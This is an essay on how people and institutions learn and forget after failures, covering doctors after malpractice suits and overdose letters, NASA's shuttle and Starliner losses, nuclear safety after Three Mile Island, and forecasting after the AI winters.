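In *Fear and Defensive Medicine*, Fang, Li and Xiang (2025) linked malpractice suits in a Chinese city to insurance records. After a suit, doctors turned away high-risk patients, operated less and ordered more tests, and their patients did no better. These changes faded within ten weeks, though they also spread to departments the suit did not name. Doctors reacted about as strongly when their hospital won as when it lost, and far more strongly after a violent attack on a colleague. Fang and colleagues therefore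 attribute the reaction mainly to psychological effects rather than financial ones.

In Florida, emergency doctors who were personally accused of malpractice changed their practice for longer. *How do Physicians Respond to Malpractice Allegations?* (Carroll, Cutler and Jena, 2021) compared them with similar doctors who had not been accused, over the four years around each accusation. Accused doctors saw 9% fewer patients, and this reduction persisted. They also spent 5% more on each patient, partly by ordering more laboratory tests and scans.

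Carroll and colleagues found that after an accusation, doctors changed how they treated all their patients. Doctors accused over a pregnant patient, for example, also treated their other patients more intensively. If they had only learned to correct a particular error, their treatment should have changed mainly for patients like the one who complained. The extra care was not limited to services that other researchers consider valuable, and doctors reacted much the same when the complaint led to no payment. The study could not determine the value of all the extra care, so some of it may have helped. But most of the evidence suggests that accusations made doctors more cautious in general rather than better at judging which patients needed more care.

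An accusation may have lasting effects because it stays open for so long. In Florida, doctors learned of a complaint an average of 15 months after the injury, and resolving it took more than two more years. Doctors in the Chinese study were often reacting to a suit against their hospital or another department. American doctors also seem to react only briefly to a complaint against a colleague. Ly cites an earlier study in which doctors ordered more scans after a complaint against somebody in their practice, but the increase soon ended.

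Obstetricians have also shown a lasting change. *The impact of medical errors on physician behavior* (Shurtz, 2013) found that their caesarean rates rose by 4% after an error that led to a lawsuit, and then kept rising. In Singh's data, an ordinary complication affected the decision to perform one for no more than three days. An error that leads to a lawsuit is presumably harder to put aside. But Carroll and colleagues note that other studies found little effect of malpractice allegations on caesarean rates, so Shurtz's result may not be typical.

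### Letters about fatal overdoses

Doctors often don't find out when a former patient dies of an overdose. Jason Doctor, a researcher at the University of Southern California, said in the 2018 KFF Health News article *Clinicians Who Learn Of A Patient's Opioid Death Modestly Cut Back* that the opioid crisis "always feels like it is happening elsewhere" to doctors who don't know of a death in their own practice. He and his colleagues tested whether telling doctors about a patient's fatal overdose would lead them to prescribe fewer opioids.

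Their trial involved 826 doctors and other prescribers in San Diego County, California, whose patients included 167 people who died of overdoses. The researchers randomly chose which prescribers got a letter from the county's medical examiner about the death, with advice on safer prescribing. They measured opioids in morphine milligram equivalents, which put drugs of different strengths on one scale. Over the first three months, the volume of opioids fell by 9.7% more among prescribers who got the letter than among those who did not.

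The effect lasted for most of the following year. In *Effect of Prescriber Notifications of Patient's Fatal Overdose on Opioid Prescribing*, Doctor, Stewart and colleagues (2023) found a 7.1% greater fall in opioid prescribing among doctors sent the letter, from the fourth month to the twelfth. The margin of error was wide, from 0.4% to 13.8%, and the bigger fall was not statistically distinguishable from the earlier effect. The letters also reduced the number of patients starting on opioids.

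The study needed a control group because opioid prescribing was falling steeply anyway. The table gives the average weekly volume per prescriber, in morphine milligram equivalents.

| Period | Letter | No letter |
|---|---|---|
| Before the letters | 328 | 329 |
| Months 1–3 | 264 | 289 |
| Months 4–12 | 132 | 142 |

Prescribers who got a letter cut their prescribing volume by 60%, while those who got none cut theirs by 57%. Without the second group, the letters would have looked far more effective than they were. The absolute difference between the groups shrank from 25 units a week to about 10, but the percentage effect persisted because total prescribing had fallen so far.

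Overprescribing of opioids was a recognised problem, so these doctors were at least moving in a sensible direction. It is less clear that they became better at choosing who should get the drugs. The letters reduced high-dose prescriptions, which carry a particular risk of overdose, in the first three months but not from the fourth month to the twelfth. The researchers did not measure whether fewer patients overdosed or whether more were left in pain.

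In a second trial, *A randomized trial looking at planning prompts to reduce opioid prescribing*, Doctor, Kelley and colleagues (2024) sent letters to 541 prescribers in Los Angeles County. About half received the standard letter. The others received a version that added an "if/when-then" plan, which told them what to do when their next patient came in with pain. Opioid volume fell by 12.85% more with the plan than without it. Among the 41 prescribers who received several letters because more than one patient had died, it fell by 31% more, but this group was small and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance.

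Everyone in the Los Angeles trial got a letter, so the trial doesn't show how prescribers would have behaved without one. It also covered only the short term. But the county's Board of Supervisors requires the medical examiner to send the standard letter, so doctors there get a new reminder whenever another patient dies instead of having to remember the last one.

### Why some changes lasted days and others a year

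Some of the variation in how long the effects lasted comes from how researchers measured them. Small effects become undetectable sooner than large ones. If both effects had halved, Keating and colleagues could hardly have distinguished the 2.1% drop in colonoscopies from zero, but the fall in warfarin prescribing would still have been noticeable. Ly followed doctors for only 60 days after a clot. The events also differed in severity. Ly's doctors had correctly diagnosed a clot and harmed no one, which is less likely to cause lasting regret than a patient's bleed.

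Feedback probably matters too. A doctor who orders extra tests for clots can soon see from the results that most of the patients she tests don't have one. A doctor who stops prescribing warfarin sees fewer bleeds, which seems to confirm that she was right, and has fewer chances to see patients do well on the drug. Her caution can therefore last even if she no longer remembers the original bleed vividly. Colonoscopy is a partial exception. Doctors who refer fewer patients for it also see fewer complications, yet referrals recovered within months. Health systems judge primary care doctors by their screening rates, and this pressure may have pushed them back to their earlier habits.

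Reminders and scrutiny could prolong a change, as with open malpractice claims. According to the opioid letter study, doctors may have responded to being observed, to an instruction from an authority, or to the harm becoming easier to recall. The trials cannot separate these explanations. If doctors responded mainly to being observed, their judgment may not have changed much, and their prescribing could drift back once they no longer felt watched.

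These explanations rest mostly on comparisons between countries, decades and medical decisions. A direct test would be to send randomly chosen doctors a letter when a patient they had left without an anticoagulant has a stroke. If those doctors then prescribed anticoagulants more often for a year, that would show that doctors can learn from harm caused by inaction, provided someone points out their part in it.

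## NASA after its shuttle losses and nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

An organisation usually has to cut a budget, move an office or rewrite a contract to give up a safeguard, so investigators can date each step. A doctor, by contrast, can drift back to old habits without anyone deciding that she should. People often cite NASA as an example of failing to retain lessons and American nuclear operators as an example of retaining them. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, made many reforms, and lost Columbia in 2003 after undoing several of them. American nuclear operators had a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 and have not had another partial meltdown since.

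### Challenger and the odds of losing a shuttle

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a solid rocket booster that a rubber O-ring should have sealed. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster motor, had recommended a delay because they feared the cold would affect the O-rings. They had no conclusive test data, and their managers overruled them. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that NASA had required the contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe, when it should have required proof that it was safe.

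The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, wrote in an appendix to its report that working engineers at NASA put the risk of losing the shuttle on any one flight at roughly 1 in 100, while managers put it at about 1 in 100,000. The chance of losing a shuttle in the first 25 flights would have been about 1 in 4,000 on the managers' estimate and 22% on the engineers'. Challenger was lost on the 25th flight, so a single accident was enough to discredit the managers' estimate, but it gave the engineers little reason to change theirs.

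NASA spent 32 months redesigning the booster joint before it flew the shuttle again, and the new joint never failed. To improve communication between its centres, NASA moved management of the shuttle from the Johnson Space Center in Houston to headquarters in Washington. It also set up a safety office at headquarters, but did not give it the direct authority over safety staff that the commission had recommended. Each centre kept its own safety organisation, which reported to the centre's director. Because NASA never adopted this part of the recommendation, it is not an example of a correction that faded over time.

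Outsiders did not think the problem was solved. In 1989 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment calculated that if the shuttle was 98% reliable, NASA had an even chance of losing another one within 34 flights. A White House committee led by the aerospace executive Norman Augustine warned in 1990 that another loss was likely within several years.

### How NASA undid its reforms

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA set out in early 1991 to cut shuttle costs by 3 to 5% a year, five years after Challenger and less than three after flights resumed. Some people believed the agency had overreacted to the Rogers Commission and that its many layers of inspection were bloated. They may have been right, since a 1994 review found that the early savings came mostly from greater efficiency and did little harm to the programme. But the cuts continued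 for most of the decade.

| | Early 1990s | Before the loss of Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People working on the shuttle | 30,091 (1993) | 17,462 (2002) |
| NASA employees among them | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 (2002) |
| Shuttle staff at headquarters | 120 (1993) | 12 (2002) |
| Shuttle budget request | $4.1 billion (1993) | $3.2 billion (2003) |
| Managing centre | Headquarters | Johnson from 1996, headquarters again from 2002 |

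The shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power in ten years. The end of the Cold War had removed the main political reason for spending heavily on astronauts. NASA kept its ambitions anyway and began building the International Space Station. From 1994 the White House budget office required NASA to cover any overspending on the station from its human space flight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme.

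In 1995 an advisory committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of the early space programme, called the shuttle "a mature and reliable system" and recommended that NASA greatly reduce its oversight. The agency's own safety panel replied that this "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at the Kennedy Space Center, wrote to President Clinton to protest against plans to end government engineers' checks on contractor work. In 1996 NASA handed most shuttle operations to a single contractor, United Space Alliance, whose fees depended partly on cutting costs. NASA also reduced its supervision, removing more than half of the mandatory inspection points.

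Johnson Space Center took back management of the shuttle in February 1996, ten years after Challenger. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, argued that this would restore the flawed structure that had existed before the accident. He resigned when Daniel Goldin, NASA's administrator, went ahead. NASA also had a hiring freeze for most of the decade and lost experienced people without replacing them, whereas at banks the share of staff who lived through a bust falls partly because banks hire many newcomers.

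By 2000 NASA had noticed the damage. Two close calls on one flight in July 1999 led Goldin to commission an independent review, which warned of "success-engendered safety optimism". NASA ended its staff cuts early and began to hire, and in 2002 a new administrator returned the shuttle's management to headquarters. But NASA also cut its five-year plan for shuttle upgrades from $1.84 billion to $1.22 billion within a year, because operating costs had risen. Managers were under pressure to finish the American core of the space station by February 2004, and staff worked evenings and weekends to meet that deadline.

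The 87 safe flights between the two accidents made the shuttle look safer than it was. In September 2001 a senior NASA official told Congress that the agency had reduced the risk by more than a factor of five. But if the risk was still 1 in 100, as the engineers had believed in 1986, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row was 42%, so the record could not show that the risk had fallen below that level. The shuttle had probably become safer, though. In 2011 NASA analysts estimated, with hindsight, that the risk of losing the crew had been about 1 in 10 at the time of Challenger, much higher than the engineers had believed, and was about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme.

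### Normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examined why NASA had kept flying with a joint it knew to be faulty. She concluded that managers had gradually come to accept warning signs as normal, rather than knowingly risking the crew's lives. She called this process the normalisation of deviance.

The shuttle was designed so that hot gas would never damage the O-rings. When it did, engineers analysed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and cleared the shuttle to fly. The next time, they expected some damage and took it as confirmation of their analysis. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with what earlier flights had survived rather than with the original design. After a January 1985 launch that followed three very cold nights, they found that gas had got past the first O-ring and reached the backup.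 This was a strong warning, but they thought such cold was unlikely to return to Florida and did not hurry to test the O-rings at low temperatures.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had repeated this sequence with the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The foam was not supposed to come off and hit the shuttle, but it often did, and NASA came to treat the damage as routine maintenance. In October 2002 the largest piece yet from one part of the tank struck a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower priority than earlier strikes of its kind. They also postponed the deadline for a fix, first until after the next launch and then until after Columbia's.

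Foam hit Columbia's wing 82 seconds after launch in January 2003. Engineers assessed the damage with a computer model designed for objects about 400 times smaller. They asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but managers refused, and without pictures the engineers could not show that the crew was in danger. People who thought the shuttle was unsafe again had to prove it. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing seven more astronauts.

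NASA still grounded the fleet several times, sometimes for months, over faults that could obviously destroy a shuttle, such as damaged wiring. After Challenger, managers also paid close attention to the engines and boosters, but this made foam seem minor by comparison. The availability heuristic would produce this kind of caution, which protects more against a repeat of the last accident than against a different one. The reforms may even have increased the danger, since the board thought that making so many changes helped convince NASA that its system was safe.

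The board had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for "more than a few years" on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. It therefore recommended an engineering authority with its own funding, no responsibility for schedules or costs, and sole power to waive technical requirements. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before NASA retired it in 2011. At a risk of 1 in 90 per flight, the chance of 22 safe flights was 78%, so they provide little evidence that the organisation had changed.

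### Near misses that reassure

Every foam strike before 2003 was a near miss, an event that could have ended in disaster but did not. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested how people interpret such events in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). They described a manager who was short of time and launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible flaw. The manager made the same decisions in three versions of the story. In the first, the mission went smoothly. In the second, the flaw caused trouble, but the spacecraft survived because of the sun's position. In the third, the sun was in the wrong place and the spacecraft was lost. Participants, who included NASA employees, judged the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the smooth mission, and much more favourably than after the loss.

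How people describe a near miss can change how they respond to it. In a 2012 study with Matthew Cronin, Dillon and Tinsley found that people became more willing to take risks when they thought of a narrow escape from a hurricane as a disaster that did not happen, and more careful when they thought of it as one that almost happened. NASA could have described a damaged O-ring either way, but its reviews mostly recorded that the joint had worked.

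A near miss is often weak evidence of safety. If one foam strike in 100 would destroy a shuttle, there is still a 61% chance that 50 strikes in a row would be harmless. People can learn from a near miss by asking how much worse it could have been, but they seldom ask when nothing was lost. Keith, Horvath and Klamar (2020), in *The more severe the merrier*, likewise found that people learn more from their errors when the consequences are more severe, although severity often depends on luck.

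### Starliner

NASA next tested a new crew vehicle with known faults in June 2024, when Boeing's Starliner capsule carried astronauts for the first time. Five thrusters failed as the capsule approached the International Space Station, and the crew could no longer fully control it. With help from the ground, they recovered four of the thrusters and docked. After weeks of tests and arguments, NASA decided to send the capsule back without its crew. The two astronauts, who had planned to stay for about eight days, came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

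The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the findings of an investigation that NASA published in February 2026. Thrusters had failed on both of Starliner's uncrewed test flights, in 2019 and 2022. Tests before the first flight had shown that the thrusters might face temperatures beyond their approved limits. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without solving the problem. During the mission, some staff felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. One interviewee compared opposing the majority to "pushing a rock uphill".

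The programme also faced familiar pressures. In the five years before the flight, it spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch date. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the repeated launch attempts had caused "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue", according to Central Florida Public Media (2026). NASA also acknowledged that wanting two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. Because it was buying a service from Boeing, it had taken a hands-off approach and knew less about the capsule than it needed to. SpaceQ (2026) reported that the capsule lacked a required backup for the engine burn that brings it home, a design flaw that went undetected from early development until shortly before the crewed launch.

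This time the cautious side won the final argument, and the capsule's return suggests that they were right. Another thruster failed during the descent, leaving only one to control movement in that direction. The investigators wrote that if that one had failed too, any crew aboard would have died. NASA had run months of ground tests before deciding, whereas in 2003 its managers had refused even to take pictures.

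NASA was slower to label the event, classifying the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, 20 months after launch. Members of its safety panel thought an earlier declaration would have made it clearer who should decide how the crew came home. The investigators wanted the classification partly so that the flight would enter NASA's accident databases, where later staff could find it. Boeing plans to fly Starliner without a crew in January 2027, according to Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026). Astronauts will have to wait until 2028 because the capsule needs further safety redesigns (Fortune, *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission*, 2026).

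### Do organisations learn more from failure?

NASA is a single case, but Madsen and Desai (2010) studied more than 4,600 launches of satellites and spacecraft in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and forgot the lessons of failure more slowly. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, organisations retained 89% of what they had learned from a failure after one year, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, half the lesson of a failure would be gone after about six years, and half the lesson of a success after about eight months.

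These figures may be wrong. In *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, Bennett and Snyder (2017) showed that the standard statistical method can find learning where there is none. The method predicts each result from the numbers of earlier successes and failures. Suppose an organisation fails at random in 1% of launches and never learns. If its launches are grouped by the number of earlier failures, each group except the last is a run of successes that ends with a failure. Within these groups, failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate. But the failure rate over the whole record never changes, so the method offsets the apparent rise by estimating that each earlier failure makes later ones less likely.

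In Bennett and Snyder's simulations, the usual test for statistical significance gave false alarms nearly half the time, instead of the expected 5%. They list Madsen and Desai's paper among those that used this kind of method, but they did not reanalyse its data, and its additional controls may have reduced the problem. When they used a different method on liver transplants, they found little sign that surgical teams did better after a failure. The 89% and 34% figures came from adding a term for forgetting to the original model, so they are no more reliable than the other results.

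In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler argued that a serious error pushes a company towards safety and away from efficiency and innovation, but that the company later swings back. They tested this on 146 drug companies from 1997 to 2004. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?*, companies ran larger clinical trials and published more about the results after a serious problem with a drug. Then public attention moved on, the lack of new problems made managers feel secure, and new products or cost savings seemed more urgent. Safety+Health's *Why do organizations repeat safety mistakes?* adds staff turnover, reorganisation and new leaders as reasons why safety lessons fade.

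NASA's history in the 1990s fits this description closely. But a swing back is not always a mistake, because a drug company that never again took a risk would develop few useful drugs. Polidoro said that neither goal is necessarily better. He objected to treating a period without serious errors as a reason to relax. NASA did this when it took safe flights as proof that it could do without inspectors.

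### What nuclear operators built after 1979

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments, thought the reactor had too much water, and cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake. That reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had urged it to warn its customers, but the company had sent no clear warning by the time of the Three Mile Island accident.

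*Driven to Distraction* argues that failures attributed to human error take up so much of an organisation's attention that it neglects other causes. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, looked beyond the operators' errors and criticised their training, the confusing control room, the regulator, and the industry's failure to share what it knew. It recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence.

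The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, and every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. About every two years INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff borrowed from other plants. The team watches and interviews workers and compares what it finds with the best practice in the industry. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1, the best, to 5. It also accredits training programmes and circulates reports of accidents and near misses, so that operators at one plant learn about failures at others.

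INPO's first president, Eugene Wilkinson, had commanded the Navy's first nuclear submarine, and the institute borrowed much of its approach from the Navy. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also contrasted the Navy's reactor programme with NASA. The programme had accumulated 5,500 reactor-years of operation without an accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, and its staff record the reason for every technical requirement, so later managers are less likely to drop a rule because they don't know its purpose. Since 1996 the programme had taught the lessons of Challenger to more than 5,000 people, while NASA had no comparable training for its own staff.

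In the early 1980s a typical American reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong. James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that by 2010 the typical number was zero. Plants had also increased their output from about 60% of the maximum to more than 90%.

INPO cannot take all the credit for the improvement. After the accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also imposed many new requirements and stationed inspectors at every plant. Shutdowns cost plants a great deal of revenue, so owners had reason to prevent them anyway. Every plant joined INPO, so there is no control group. Still, the improvement lasted for decades, long after most of the people who remembered 1979 had retired. It was also a reduction in actual failures, since operators who had merely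 become timid would have shut down more often, not less. The evidence of recalibration is therefore stronger for the nuclear industry than for NASA, at least for the faults that shutdowns reveal.

### Why each plant had reason to police the others

Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because nuclear companies believed that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against them all. A careless operator could therefore ruin a careful company hundreds of miles away. Most nuclear utilities in the 1980s were also regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they lost little by sharing their methods. Banks and rating agencies, by contrast, could gain customers when a rival was careful.

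Insurance gives nuclear operators a financial stake in one another's safety. Under federal law, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, the owners of every other reactor must contribute. The maximum contribution is now more than $150 million per reactor. The utilities also own a mutual insurer, which covers damage to their plants and the cost of replacing lost power. It requires members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A poor inspection can therefore cost a company money, which keeps up the pressure to operate safely during long periods without accidents.

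INPO keeps its ratings secret from the public, but chief executives learn how each other's plants have done at an annual meeting. Rees found that embarrassment in front of peers was a powerful motive, but it did not always work. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect before the NRC shut it down in 1987 because operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's directors that its management was at fault, and the company soon replaced its top executives. The industry could discipline its members partly because a regulator had the power to close plants.

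### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant that had the near miss in 1977, found a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure cooling water. The NRC later estimated that the plant's condition had created about a 6 in 1,000 chance of core damage over a year, one of the highest figures for any event since Three Mile Island.

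For years, workers had seen rust-coloured deposits on the lid, and rust had clogged air filters so quickly that staff changed them every few days. They came to accept the clogging as routine, much as NASA had come to accept foam loss. The NRC had wanted the plant to close for an inspection by the end of 2001, but let it run until mid-February 2002. The agency's inspector general found that it had done so largely to spare the owner, FirstEnergy, financial harm. INPO's inspectors had not found the corrosion either.

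Davis-Besse exposed a weakness in how the industry measured success. A plant can run for years without an automatic shutdown while its reactor lid corrodes, and its owner may even postpone inspections to keep it running. The low shutdown rate was evidence that plants were operating better, but it was a poor indicator of this kind of danger.

The plant stayed closed for two years, at a cost of about $600 million, and FirstEnergy later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC. The NRC ordered inspections of other reactor lids. In 2004 INPO published principles for a strong nuclear safety culture, and it began to look more closely at how managers treated bad news. The nuclear industry made these changes after a near miss, whereas NASA had made similar ones only after a second fatal accident. The 1977 near miss at the same plant had produced no such response, so the institutions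 built after 1979 seem to have helped.

### Fukushima and the new rules

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut its power, and three reactors melted down. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible there but had not strengthened the plant's defences. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator and closed all its reactors for a time. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi estimated that higher electricity prices after the closures led people to heat their homes less, and that this killed more people than the accident itself.

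American operators responded although they had not had an accident of this kind themselves. They bought portable pumps and generators for every plant and stored more at two national depots, which can deliver them anywhere in the country within about a day. The NRC required such preparations in 2012. But in January 2019, after less than eight years, its commissioners dropped one of the stricter demands. They voted 3 to 2 against a proposed rule that would have required all plants to protect this equipment against the larger floods and earthquakes that were possible according to new studies. The plants kept the equipment, and those hazards were left to case-by-case review.

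The government itself began to loosen the rules more broadly in 2025. In May, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations by November 2026, decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and reconsider its assumption that even small doses of radiation carry some risk. In June he dismissed one of its commissioners. The Department of Energy took over approval of some experimental reactors from the NRC, and NPR reported in January 2026 that the department had cut hundreds of pages from its safety and security requirements for them.

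Supporters argue that the NRC became too cautious after 1979 and that slow approvals kept the country dependent on fossil fuels, whose pollution kills far more people than nuclear power does. If they are right about a particular rule, removing it would correct an overreaction, as NASA hoped to do in 1991. But NASA's early cuts seemed harmless, and it kept cutting without a reliable way to tell which inspections it could spare. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that a few years without one would not show whether the new rules were safe.

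INPO's inspections and the mutual insurer do not depend on the NRC's rulebook, and the owners of existing plants still have reason to watch each other. But the NRC's power to close a plant gave INPO's criticism much of its force at Peach Bottom. Several of the experimental reactors also belong to start-ups that compete for investors and have no operating record. An accident at a start-up's reactor could hurt every established plant, and the owners of those plants have much less influence over a start-up than they had over one another in 1979.

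## AI researchers after the AI winters

Before the 2000s, failures in artificial intelligence research rarely hurt anyone, but funders lost patience when the machines researchers had promised did not arrive. An AI winter is a period when funding for the field and belief in it fall after such failures. Historians usually count two, one in the mid-1970s and one from the late 1980s to the early 1990s. Some researchers had given dates for their promises, so later writers could check whether forecasts improved afterwards or only became more pessimistic. Researchers also made the opposite mistake and kept avoiding an idea after the case against it had weakened.

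### Promises before 1973

In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the champion in a match until 40 years after his prediction. Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many such predictions to their original sources for the foundation Open Philanthropy, dates the peak of the hype to 1956–1973. Some of the earliest researchers thought human-level AI might take only a couple of decades of work. They were confident partly because they believed a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human thought.

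Later writers have made the founders sound even more confident than they were. Simon is often quoted as saying in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article made so many other mistakes (for example, it called Alan Turing "Ronald") that the quotation is poor evidence.

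The mathematician I. J. Good became less optimistic before the first AI winter. In 1962 he guessed that intelligent machines would set off an explosive advance in science in 1978, 16 years later. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, 24 years later, give or take ten years.

Most of Good's colleagues may never have been as hopeful as the field's famous researchers. In 1972 the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near the field. Of these, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected them later. So nearly three quarters had avoided the founders' mistake before the worst of the funding cuts, and they had less to correct afterward.

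### How the first winter came

Machine translation was the first big disappointment. In 1966 a committee of seven scientists told the American government that no computer had translated general scientific text and that none would soon. The government then cancelled its funding for translation projects.

The next disappointment involved the perceptron, a simple neural network developed by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between its units. Take a perceptron with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. It answers yes when

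w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ > θ,

where training sets the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold θ. Suppose it should answer yes when exactly one input is 1. It has to answer no when both inputs are 0, so θ cannot be negative. It has to answer yes to either input alone, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then their sum is greater than θ too, and the perceptron wrongly answers yes when both inputs are 1. No amount of training can fix this.

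A network with a second layer of units can detect when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and a final unit turns on if the first is on and the second is off. In the 1960s, however, nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Seymour Papert proved a series of limits on single-layer perceptrons in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. They also wrote that they believed, but could not prove, that networks with more layers would disappoint as well.

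In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI research for Britain's Science Research Council and concluded that no part of the field had produced the major impact that researchers had promised. The British government ended its support for AI research at all but two universities. In the United States, the Mansfield Amendment had required the Pentagon to fund only research with a clear military use, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, cut its spending on AI at about the same time.

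These cuts were only partly a judgment on AI. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, notes that growth in American science funding had slowed from about 1965, when agencies began to ask for quicker practical results. Historians disagree about how severe the winter was. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who wrote a history of the field, called the years from about 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes" because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up.

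### Who had learned what

British funders stayed cautious for about ten years. In the early 1980s, after Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, the British government restored the money it had cut after Lighthill's report. The United States also responded by setting up a research consortium. A few AI programs were making money by then, which was some new evidence in the field's favour, but fear of losing to Japan was a separate reason to spend.

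Researchers stayed cautious for longer, at least about human-level AI. Muehlhauser found only three forecasts published from 1971 to 1992 of when it would arrive, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by David Waltz. All three extrapolated trends in computing power. He knows of no expert survey on the question between Michie's survey and one in 2005. According to all the histories he read, most researchers had begun to realise by the mid-1970s how hard the problem was.

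It is hard to tell whether researchers who stopped giving dates had better judgment or only wanted to avoid embarrassment. A forecaster who has learned that a problem is harder than she thought can give a later date or a wider range that others can eventually check. In 1977 John McCarthy, who had founded Stanford's AI project, gave a range of five to 500 years. Unlike the finance chiefs' ranges, which were too narrow to contain the next year's return, his was so wide that it could hardly be wrong and helped nobody to plan.

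Drew McDermott of Yale wrote in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976) that the field had always been on the border of respectability and therefore of "crackpottery". According to a summary in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, he described three mistakes that researchers made. One was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what the programmer hopes a piece of code does. A programmer who calls a procedure UNDERSTAND may start to believe that it understands. McDermott's remedy was to give the procedure a meaningless name and see whether anyone still thought it understood. This would help researchers tell which programs worked without making them more pessimistic about every program, so it is closer to recalibration than to a general retreat from forecasting.

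### The panel that described a second winter

The next boom came from expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists to a narrow task. One called R1, which configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser thinks the hype was mainly about such products, not human-level AI, so companies could oversell them while researchers stayed cautious about human-level AI.

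Experienced researchers saw the danger. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a discussion that McDermott chaired at the American Association for Artificial Intelligence's 1984 conference. He described a worst case in which, five years later, the Pentagon's programme to build autonomous vehicles had collapsed, Japan had given up on the Fifth Generation, every start-up had failed, and researchers had hurriedly renamed their projects. Some people called this an "AI Winter", after nuclear winter. McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely, and the panellists disagreed about what would happen.

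| Panellist | Expectation in 1984 |
|---|---|
| Drew McDermott, Yale | A collapse was unlikely, but researchers should discipline themselves to prevent one |
| Roger Schank, Yale | Disappointed companies would complain to senior officials, and support would suffer |
| Ron Ohlander, DARPA | Some companies would fail, but government funding would hold and probably grow |
| B. Chandrasekaran, Ohio State | The bubble would shrink without bursting, bringing an "AI dusk" |
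| John McDermott, Carnegie Mellon | Disappointed customers would become better informed and would not withdraw support |

Schank's prediction came closest to what happened. In 1987 the market for the specialised computers that ran many AI programs collapsed, because cheaper desktop machines could do the same work. Expert systems, including R1, proved expensive to maintain. New managers at DARPA cut spending on AI in the late 1980s, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals.

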